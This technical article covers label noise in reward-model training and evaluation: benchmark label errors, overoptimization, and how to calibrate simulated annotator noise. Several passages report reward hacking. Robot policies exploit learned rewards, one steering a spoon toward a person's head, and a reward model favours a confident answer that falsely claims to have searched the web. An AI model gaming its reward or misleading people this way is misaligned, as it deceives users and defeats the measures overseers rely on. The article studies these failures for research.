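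An overall score can also combine subsets with different accuracy ceilings. GPT-6 scored 99.3 percent on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text, but 86.5 percent on its ordinary chat pairs. Judging the chat pairs depends more on taste, but GPT-6 was still below the ceiling there, since JEV scored 93.4 percent.

Li and colleagues then checked the labels. From a subset of 990 items, they took all 163 on which JEV or GPT-6 had disagreed with the label, plus 20 on which both had agreed with it. A team member and an AI model each judged these items without seeing the labels or the answers from JEV and GPT-6. They disagreed on 39 items, which one of the authors then decided.

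The errors were concentrated in HaluEval. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of its answers, and according to the human check, they were right on 24. In 23 of those 24 cases, an answer had been labeled a hallucination although the evidence supported it. The check overturned 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels in the subset, or 11.7 percent. A perfect judge would therefore have scored 88.3 percent against the original labels. JEV had scored 87.5 percent and GPT-6 86.7 percent, so both appeared to be at that ceiling. With corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8 percent and GPT-6 scored 98.3 percent, which put GPT-6 ahead.

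JudgeBench's labels proved much more reliable. Of the 69 pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 gave different answers, the check confirmed the label on 57, found it wrong on one, and was inconclusive on the other 11. Both judges contradicted the label on 15 other pairs, and the check agreed with them on only one. JEV's low score on JudgeBench therefore reflects its own mistakes.

The people who did this check knew the study's purpose, and they reviewed disputed items rather than a random sample. The check also missed most cases in which both judges agreed with a wrong label. It overturned none of the 20 control labels, but 20 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. The true share of wrong labels in HaluEval could therefore be higher than 11.7 percent.

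### Noisy training labels don't set the same limit

The ceiling on measured accuracy comes from errors in the test labels. Errors in the training labels can make a model worse, but they don't prevent it from scoring higher on a cleaner test. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, about a third of the training labels went against the likelier answer. The model still learned to pick the likelier answer almost every time, so it would have scored close to 100 percent on test labels without errors.

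This works because independent errors cancel out over many similar examples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Im and Li that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data is well structured. But language is much harder to learn from than a single number, so a reward model needs far more than 1,000 labels before the label errors average out.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers only 63 percent of the time. The models scored 86 percent on a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where another team had reported a mean human score of 75 percent. The pairs in that test were probably clearer than those in the training data, so the 63 and 86 percent figures don't measure the same skill. But they show that 63 percent agreement in the training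 data doesn't limit a model to 63 percent, or even 75.5 percent, elsewhere.

Noisy labels do more harm when there is little data. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on 2,000 summary comparisons. The four training sets were the pairs with the lowest agreement, the pairs with the highest agreement, a balanced range, and a random sample. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate on held-out comparisons. Its scores for other summaries had a correlation of −0.13 with experts' coherence ratings, compared with 0.54 for the model trained on a balanced range.

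The balanced range produced a better model than the high-agreement pairs, and the best overall, probably because unanimous pairs often differ in obvious ways and teach a model little about subtle differences. The ranking of the top three is uncertain because only one model was trained per dataset. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that discarding every disputed pair will improve a reward model.

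Errors that annotators share don't average out. On the same helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness test, Anthropic's largest reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time preferring a thorough but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a response that claimed to have searched Google but got details of the Electoral College wrong. Anthropic hadn't expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so the model may have learned from their labels to reward answers that merely sound informed. The researchers offer another explanation, which is that people wrote these responses and the model had trained only on text from AI models.

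### High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy

Even a reward model that is right on nearly every test pair can lead to bad behaviour when a policy is optimized against it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with simulated robots, whose true reward was known. They trained small reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts at a task, then used reinforcement learning to optimize a policy against each one. In these runs, the preference labels had no errors:

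| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data. The reward model learned to give more reward the further the spoon moved in that direction, but not that the spoon should stop at the mouth. This rule ranked the test examples almost perfectly, but the optimized policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, which the reward model scored higher than successful feeding.

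Tien and colleagues then added four kinds of noise to the simulated preferences, including random flips of 10 percent of labels and choices drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies did much worse. With Bradley–Terry noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policy was far worse, even though the simulated annotator had mislabelled less than 3 percent of pairs. Collecting more comparisons from this annotator didn't help and seemed to make the policy worse.

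On the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels when measured on behaviour from the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). It was further away on the behaviour that the policies produced during optimization (0.164 against 0.130). Test pairs resemble the training data, so the test couldn't detect this larger error.

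These were small neural networks controlling simulated robots, with results averaged over three random seeds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. The cause probably does carry over, because optimization also leads language models to produce responses unlike those in the test set. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since people also disagree more about such pairs. But optimization produces more and more high-scoring responses, so accuracy on an ordinary test set overstates how accurately the reward model ranks them.

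## Choosing realistic noise for a simulated experiment

Anyone running a gold-and-proxy experiment has to decide how many labels to reverse and on which pairs, and that decision can determine which method performs best. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trained two kinds of reward model on 40,000 simulated labels. One used the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the other was an ordinary classifier that learned to tell chosen responses from rejected ones without seeing them in pairs. In best-of-500 sampling, the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 percent of labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as the noise increased.

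Sun and colleagues varied the error rate from 5 to 38 percent, a range they describe as realistic for people. Two simulated annotators would agree on 90 to 95 percent of pairs at the lowest error rate and 53 to 62 percent at the highest, depending on how the errors are spread across pairs. Nearly all published agreement rates for people choosing between two responses lie between these extremes, so the range is wide enough, but neither end resembles an ordinary preference dataset.

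### What a flip rate means as an agreement rate

Most simulations use uniform flips, which reverse every label with the same probability. If two simulated annotators start from the same gold preference and each has their own random flips, the equal-error formula gives their agreement rate:

| Labels flipped | Agreement between two simulated annotators | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | Higher than in any of the five early studies |
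| 20% | 68% | Slightly below OpenAI's trained annotators (72%) |
| 25% | 62.5% | About the same as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers (62–66%) |
| 30% | 58% | Below almost all published rates for comparing responses |
| 35% | 54.5% | Slightly below people comparing how persuasive two arguments are (56%) |
| 40% | 52% | Almost the same as guessing |

Coste and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent. Under uniform label flips, 60 percent agreement corresponds to flipping about 28 percent of labels, and 75 percent agreement to flipping about 15 percent.

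The table applies only if the labels contain no disagreement before the flips. Many experiments add flips to labels from people or from several AI judges, who already disagree with each other. Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the majority's lead on every pair by 1 − 2f, and agreement depends on the square of the lead. If the agreement rate was a before the flips, it becomes

$$a' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)^2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

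For example, if two annotators agree on 72 percent of pairs and an experimenter randomly flips 20 percent of each annotator's labels, agreement falls to 58 percent. Starting from clean gold labels, the experimenter would have to flip 30 percent to get the same agreement.

### From clean gold labels to 25 percent flips

The original gold-and-proxy experiment had no label noise, so two simulated annotators would have agreed on every pair. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results and they returned to always preferring the response with the higher gold score. Such labels show which response is better but not how confident the gold model is, so the proxies' scores came out on the wrong scale. The researchers corrected this afterwards by rescaling each proxy to fit a validation set that contained the gold model's probabilities. Rescaling doesn't change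 which response scores highest, so it had no effect on best-of-n sampling.

Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels, a number they took from a disagreement rate instead of an error rate. The resulting agreement of 62.5 percent happens to suit their experiment, because their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team trained on its crowdworkers' labels, and those crowdworkers probably agreed with each other 62 to 66 percent of the time.

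The flips also made overoptimization visible with fewer samples. Without them, Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling. Their compute budget limited them to 12,500 responses per prompt, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts, while Gao and colleagues had gone up to 60,000. Adding noise is a reasonable way to compare remedies, but the amount of overoptimization in these experiments is not an estimate of how much people's labels would cause.

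Noise made ensembles look more valuable when measured by percentage gain in score, but not by win rate. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, combining five proxies improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single proxy when the labels were clean and by about 75 percent when a quarter were wrong. But the rate at which the ensemble's response beat a single proxy's hardly changed. For the rule that subtracts a penalty when the proxies disagree, it was 57.2 percent without noise and 58.2 percent with it. A percentage gain depends on the baseline score, and a single proxy trained on noisy labels reaches a lower score, so much of the jump from 30 to 75 percent could come from the lower baseline.

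In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which greatly reduced quality. The more cautious ensemble rules needed only 0.01. Penalizing disagreement among the proxies also kept the policy away from responses that they scored differently. With this penalty, the variance among the five scores rose by about 20 percent during training, whereas it grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized their average.

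Coste and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 35 percent flips, and the ensembles still helped. At that rate, two annotators would agree only 54.5 percent of the time, so this is a stress test rather than a second realistic case. Given the results at 0, 25 and 35 percent, ensembles would probably also help at 15 percent, which corresponds to the upper end of human agreement, but the results don't show by how much.

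### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues had a better basis for choosing their noise because they could compare the simulation with an experiment on human labels. Their simulator used 13 annotators, each a different prompt given to one of three OpenAI models, and flipped 25 percent of the resulting labels. They trained reward models on labels from people, from this simulator and from a single GPT-4 prompt without flips. They then optimized policies against each reward model and tracked how often the policies' outputs beat a reference model's.

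With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell. The simulator reproduced this pattern, but with the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate kept rising. This would have misled anyone choosing a method, because with GPT-4's labels, selecting the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than reinforcement learning, while with human labels, reinforcement learning did better.

The flips caused most of the difference. Overoptimization disappeared when Dubois and colleagues removed the flips but kept all 13 annotators, and it appeared when they added flips to the single GPT-4 annotator. They had tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent and chose 25 because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization, not because it matched how often people disagree.

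Their own measurements show that it was too high to match people. They measured variability as the rate at which one annotator disagreed with the majority of three others:

| Annotators | Disagreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 |

It is possible to work out which flip rate would have given 0.35. If the simulated annotators' original errors were equally likely on every pair, a disagreement of 0.26 means that each of them was wrong on 19.8 percent of pairs, and 0.35 requires 26.8 percent. Flipping a share f of labels raises the error rate from e to e + f(1 − 2e), so

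$$f = \frac{0.268 - 0.198}{1 - 2 \times 0.198} \approx 0.12$$

In the coin-toss case, annotators split evenly on 52 percent of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Flipping labels affects agreement only on the unanimous 48 percent, so matching human variability requires a flip rate of about 15 percent. A flip rate of roughly 12 to 15 percent would therefore have been realistic. At 25 percent, two simulated annotators would agree on only 55 or 56 percent of pairs.

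By the same arithmetic, the tested rate of 17.5 percent gives a variability of 0.37 to 0.39, which is already higher than people's, but it produced no overoptimization. If the result is reliable, random label noise at a human level can't explain the overoptimization Dubois and colleagues saw with human labels. Something else in those labels must have contributed, such as a taste the crowdworkers shared, and the extra flips in the simulation made up for its absence.

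The result may not be reliable, though, because each flip rate seems to have had only one reward model. Coste and colleagues had five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed, and even with clean labels, some led to overoptimization and others didn't. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not lead to it. The threshold between 17.5 and 25 percent could easily move with another seed.

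A further comparison also suggests that the simulator was too noisy. Dubois and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on different labels and had people judge the results:

| Labels used for training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a more faithful simulator trains a worse model. But the human labels, which the simulator is supposed to imitate, produced the best model, so a fully faithful simulator should have produced a similar one. Noise is probably only part of the reason the actual simulator didn't, since GPT-4's nearly consistent labels also produced a model 5 points worse than the human labels did, presumably because GPT-4's preferences differ from people's. The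 simulator remains useful for its intended purpose of ranking training methods, because its ranking almost matched the one from human labels (a correlation of 0.98).

### Flips added to existing labels

Other experiments flip labels in published datasets instead of using a gold model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy is unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels are flipped.

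Flipping 30 percent of the labels lowered the models' accuracy to between 79 and 95 percent of their best. These percentages look high partly because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70 percent, guessing would achieve 71 percent of that. Keeping 95 percent would mean an accuracy of 66.5 percent, a modest loss, but keeping 79 percent would mean about 55 percent, and the model would have lost most of what it had learned. The 79 percent came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. A chat-trained version of the same model kept 93 percent.

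The flips also added to existing errors. If 24.5 percent of Anthropic's labels were already wrong, flipping 30 percent raises the share to about 40 percent, and two annotators with that error rate would agree only 52 percent of the time. Reward models still learned something useful from such data, which is good evidence that noise at a human level won't ruin a reward model's accuracy when there are tens of thousands of labels.

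Shen and colleagues explain this robustness by the models' confidence. As the noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent but mostly stayed on the correct side. The Bradley–Terry loss should have this effect. If 30 percent of clean labels are flipped uniformly at random, even the most obvious winner is labeled the loser 30 percent of the time, so a well-calibrated model never predicts more than 70 percent. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect this loss of confidence. It also doesn't show how a reward model behaves under optimization.

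In 2026, Cho and colleagues flipped 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels to test PLC-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that decides during training whether to trust a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. If the starting labels were clean, those settings would correspond to agreement of 90.5, 82, 68 and 58 percent. The starting labels came from GPT-4, through the UltraFeedback dataset. If 13 percent of them were already wrong, the noisiest setting contained about 35 percent errors. On an 80-question test, PLC-DPO beat a model trained by the ordinary method on unflipped labels 67, 66, 71 and 62 percent of the time at the four settings. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the peak at 20 percent could be due to chance.

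The PLC-DPO experiments also included a test that imitates close calls. Instead of flipping labels, it replaced up to 30 percent of the pairs with ties, pairs whose two responses had equal scores, so their labels were random. If the other labels were clean, 30 percent ties would give 85 percent agreement and a 15 percent label error rate, which is much milder noise than flipping 30 percent of the labels. PLC-DPO's lead over ordinary training on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of ties rose, a strength that a simulation with only flipped labels would not have shown.

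### Which pairs the errors fall on

Uniform flips are unrealistic in one obvious way. They reverse the label as often when one response is excellent and the other is nonsense as when the two are almost equally good. People make most of their errors on close pairs. Gap-dependent noise imitates this by drawing each label at random, with

$$P(\text{better response chosen}) = \sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$$

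where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an added setting, β, for how well annotators can tell responses apart. At β = 0 they guess, and as β grows their choices approach the gold model's.

Some evidence suggests that the added realism doesn't matter. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compared uniform flips, gap-dependent noise and a third kind that adds a random error to each response's gold score. The experiments used direct preference optimization to train a 770-million-parameter model on simulated labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and helpful conversation. At the same label error rate, all three kinds of noise reduced performance by about the same amount. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points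 when the error rate was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent.

An experimenter who starts from an agreement rate still has to choose between the noise patterns, because they imply different error rates at the same agreement rate. The experiment didn't cover overoptimization against a proxy, and it measured only how often the trained model beat the original, not by how much.

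The pattern matters even more when an experiment tests a method for finding or correcting wrong labels. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and about a quarter of all labels are wrong. With uniform flips, a fifth of the errors fall on the pairs with a gap of 4, where almost any trained model's scores will contradict them. With gap-dependent noise, only about 1.5 percent do, and two thirds fall on pairs with a gap of 0.2 or 0.5. A method that looks for labels that strongly contradict the model's scores will therefore do much better with uniform flips. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that discarding labels with low model confidence helped considerably with some kinds of noise and not with others.

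Uniform flips also remove information about the size of the gap. At 25 percent flips, the better response wins 75 percent of the time on every pair, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. But no set of scores can put every pair 1.1 points apart. If A is 1.1 above B and B is 1.1 above C, then A is 2.2 above C, which implies that A beats C 90 percent of the time, not the 75 percent in the labels. The scores that minimize the loss are therefore a compromise between pairs. With gap-dependent noise, the labels follow the same formula as the reward model, so a model with enough data can recover the gold gaps up to the factor β.

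A simulation that draws labels from the Bradley–Terry model and then trains a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the reward model ideal conditions. Real annotators may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which is a reason to be cautious about the results.

An experimenter can also make errors depend on the gap by using a dataset with graded preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes a training method that turns four levels of preference strength into probabilities that the chosen response is better, for example 95, 85, 75 and 65 percent. If annotators used each level equally often, those probabilities would give 70.5 percent agreement and a label error rate of 20 percent, close to the figures for trained annotators. The probabilities are arbitrary, so the experimenter would still need to adjust them to match a measured agreement rate.

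### Why β has to be calibrated

You can't tell how much noise a value of β will produce without knowing the gold scores, because one gold model may spread its scores over 2 points and another over 20. To get 25 percent errors, Gao, Alon and Metzler needed the equivalent of β = 0.8 for summaries but 1.33 for conversations. Interpolating between their settings gives an error rate at β = 1 of about 21 percent for summaries and 29 percent for conversations.

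They found the noise setting for each target error rate by taking 1,000 pairs and increasing the noise in steps of 0.01 until enough labels were wrong. This procedure is sound, but their targets have a weak basis. They state that 20 to 40 percent of real preference labels are noisy, and for human annotators they cite 19 to 37 percent on MT-bench. Those two numbers are disagreement rates, not error rates, because they were calculated by subtracting the judges' agreement rates of 81 and 63 percent from 100.

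Calibrating directly to an agreement rate avoids this confusion, because agreement is what studies of people measure:

1. Choose a target agreement rate from the human study that most resembles the simulated dataset. It should compare two annotators from the same pool who chose between two responses.
2. Score at least 1,000 of the actual training pairs with the gold model and calculate each gap.
3. For a trial value of β, calculate p = σ(β × gap) for each pair and average p² + (1 − p)². This is the agreement rate that two simulated annotators would have. Raise β if it is below the target and lower it if it is above.
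4. Draw one label for each pair with the final β, and use the same labels for every method in the comparison.
5. Report the agreement rate a and the label error rate e, which is the average of 1 − p, along with β and the spread of the gaps.
6. Repeat the experiment with one lower and one higher target.

Step 3 doesn't require drawing any labels, because averaging the probabilities gives the error rate. Counting errors on 1,000 drawn labels instead would add a margin of error of ±2.7 points at an error rate of 25 percent.

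Step 2 has to use the training pairs because the gaps depend on how an experimenter picks the responses. Sun and colleagues took ten responses to each prompt and paired either the best with the worst or the two in the middle. On average, the gap between the two middle responses was similar to the gap between two chosen at random. The gap between the best and worst was much larger, so the same β would produce far fewer errors on those pairs.

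Keeping the labels fixed in step 4 matters when training passes over the data more than once. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies for five epochs, so drawing new labels in each epoch would have given every pair five labels and averaged out much of the noise.

### A worked example

Take again equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and set β to 1:

| Reward gap | Better response chosen | Labels wrong | Two annotators agree |
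|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **25%** | **68%** |

Uniform flips with the same 25 percent error rate would give only 62.5 percent agreement. To reach 68 percent, they would have to reverse just 20 percent of labels. Whether an experimenter imitating annotators with 68 percent agreement should make 20 or 25 percent of the labels wrong therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

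For the same five gaps, other targets require these settings:

| Target agreement | β | Label error rate | Uniform flips with the same agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 | 32% | 28% |
| 63% | 0.70 | 29% | 24.5% |
| 68% | 1.00 | 25% | 20% |
| 72% | 1.33 | 21% | 17% |
| 75% | 1.65 | 18% | 15% |

Real gaps more often follow a roughly normal distribution, and the starting point then depends on β times the standard deviation of the gap. Values of 1, 1.4, 2 and 3.2 for this product give agreement of about 59, 64, 70 and 78 percent, with error rates of 32.5, 27.5, 22 and 16 percent. Sun and colleagues publish nearly the same error rates for this case but relate them to the variance of a single response's score. Their numbers fit only if the variance is that of the gap, which is twice as large.

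Dropping ties can raise the agreement rate considerably, so if a human study dropped them, the experimenter should calibrate the simulation on similarly clear pairs. In the example with β = 1, leaving out the fifth of pairs with a gap of 0.2 raises agreement from 68 to 72 percent. So if a published rate of 72 percent excludes the closest fifth of pairs, β should be 1, not 1.33. This is an approximation, because annotators don't call ties exactly on the pairs with the closest gold scores.

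The formula also makes slips rare on obvious pairs, such as 2 percent at a gap of 4, and real annotators probably slip more often. For OpenAI's summarization data, the comparison with a majority of three put the error rate between about 17.5 and 20 percent at 72 percent agreement. At that agreement, uniform flips give 17 percent, just below the range, and gap-dependent noise gives 21 percent, just above it. A mixture with β = 1.9 and a further 5 percent of labels flipped at random fits better, giving 72 percent agreement and 20 percent errors across the five gaps. Gap-dependent noise alone is a reasonable default, but the extra flips are worth adding when an experiment tests whether a method can find mistakes.

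Agreement rates of 63 and 75 percent can serve as the low-agreement and high-agreement settings, since they cover most of the published range for general chat. A third setting with clean labels is useful for separating the effect of noise from overoptimization that would happen anyway. Each setting also needs several random seeds, because a difference between two noise levels could otherwise be no larger than the difference between two proxies trained on identical data.

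A report should also state whether the validation labels contain noise. Coste and colleagues give their proxies' validation accuracy as 60 to 75 percent. If the validation labels were clean, that is how often the proxies picked the better response. If a quarter of those labels were flipped as well, the proxies picked it 70 to 100 percent of the time.

### Shared biases and opposed tastes

Under both uniform flips and gap-dependent noise, the gold preference remains the majority label on every pair, so neither simulates a bias that most annotators share.

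Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated such a bias. Their paper, *ABC-Align*, studies how to train on a few human labels together with many labels from another model, called the teacher. Relying almost entirely on the simulated teacher's labels worked best when the teacher had no bias, because there were so many of them. Mixing in the human labels worked best once the teacher had a systematic bias. In the paper's formula for the training error, the random part shrinks as the number of labels grows, but the part due to bias doesn't. An experiment with only random flips would have favoured relying on the teacher.

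An experimenter can add a shared bias to a gold-and-proxy experiment by changing the score that the annotators see. For example, they could add 1.5 points to the longer response before drawing the label, but still judge the policy by the original gold score. If the shorter response is really better by 0.5 points, annotators see a gap of 1 in favour of the longer one. At β = 1, 73 percent of them choose the worse response, and two annotators agree 61 percent of the time, the same rate as for unbiased annotators on a pair with a real gap of 1. The experimenter should therefore report two error rates, one against the annotators' majority preference (27 percent on this pair) and one against the gold preference (73 percent).

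Researchers can also use human data to set the size of the bias. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer response 62 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for their simulated annotators. People preferred responses with lists 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the simulated annotators. The simulated annotators got these biases from the language models they were built on. A gold reward model trained on human preferences may have the same biases, but they then count as true quality, so the experiment can't detect a policy that exploits them.

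Simulating groups with opposed tastes requires more than one gold model. AlpacaFarm did this on a small scale by telling one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. In a fuller version, each simulated annotator would belong to a group with its own gold score and draw labels from that score. If two groups are the same size and want opposite things, their combined labels look like coin tosses, so the proxy learns the same thing as it would from close calls. The evaluation has to differ, however, because either response is fine in a close call, while here every response the policy writes will disappoint one of the groups. The experimenter therefore has to report quality separately for each group, and a method that learns individual tastes also needs to know which annotator gave each label.
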